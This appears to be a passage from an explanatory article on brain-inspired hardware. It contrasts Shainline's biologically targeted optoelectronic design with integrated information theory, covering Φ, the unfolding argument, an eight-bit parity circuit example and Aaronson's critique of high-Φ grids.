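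Shainline follows this advice in some ways. He uses light only for simple on-off signals, leaves the weighting to circuits that can do it easily, and says that his devices naturally behave like neurons. But several of his targets come straight from biology, including the number of connections per neuron, the arrangement of wafers in columns like those in the cortex, and the short path length of the hippocampus. Short paths help a brain because its signals are slow, but an extra step adds very little delay in a machine whose neurons can fire every 50 nanoseconds, so the best design might have longer paths and far fewer connections.

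Laydevant and colleagues recommend looking to neuroscience for principles that work in any material. They note that most of the ideas modern AI shares with neuroscience, such as learning by prediction, are of this kind. Developers have implemented those ideas in software on ordinary chips.

### Integrated information theory

Shainline's argument is easy to confuse with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that also uses the phrase "information integration". The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect each other as a whole, which it measures with a quantity called Φ (phi). To find Φ, a researcher calculates how much each way of cutting the system into parts would change the system's influence on its own past and future states. The cut that changes this influence least determines Φ,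 so Φ is zero if some cut changes nothing.

Φ measures the physical structure of causes inside a machine, while Shainline focuses on how quickly and widely the machine's parts can share results. His account of specialised processors draws on two books about consciousness, by Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene, but these support a different theory from the one behind Φ. In their theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many such processors at once. Neither theory makes a high Φ a requirement for a machine to be intelligent.

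*The unfolding argument* (Doerig and colleagues, 2019), a paper against theories of this kind, also argues directly that Φ can't explain intelligent behaviour. Under the theory, a system in which signals only move forward has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. A network with feedback can have a higher Φ, but for any task of limited length, an engineer can replace it with a longer network without feedback, using a separate copy of the original for each time step. The two networks give the same output for every input, even though their values of Φ can differ.

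For example, two small circuits can both report whether a string of eight binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The first reads one digit at a time and keeps a running answer in a memory cell, which feeds back into the next calculation. The second passes the digits through a row of seven logic gates and uses each gate once. Both give the same answer for all 256 possible strings, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which circuit has feedback.

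Tononi and his colleagues accept that behaviour and consciousness can separate in this way. They have argued that a conventional computer simulating a brain would have a very low Φ and no experience comparable to a person's, even if it acted exactly like one. On their view, the hardware might determine whether an intelligent machine is conscious, but it would not determine how intelligent it is.

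High Φ doesn't guarantee intelligence either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing useful. Tononi accepted this consequence as well.

Feedback can still save hardware. The circuit with a memory cell needs one gate however long the string is, while the unfolded version needs another gate for each extra digit. Unfolding a network that runs for millions of steps would require millions of copies of it, so an engineer would have good reason to build the version with feedback even though both behave the same.
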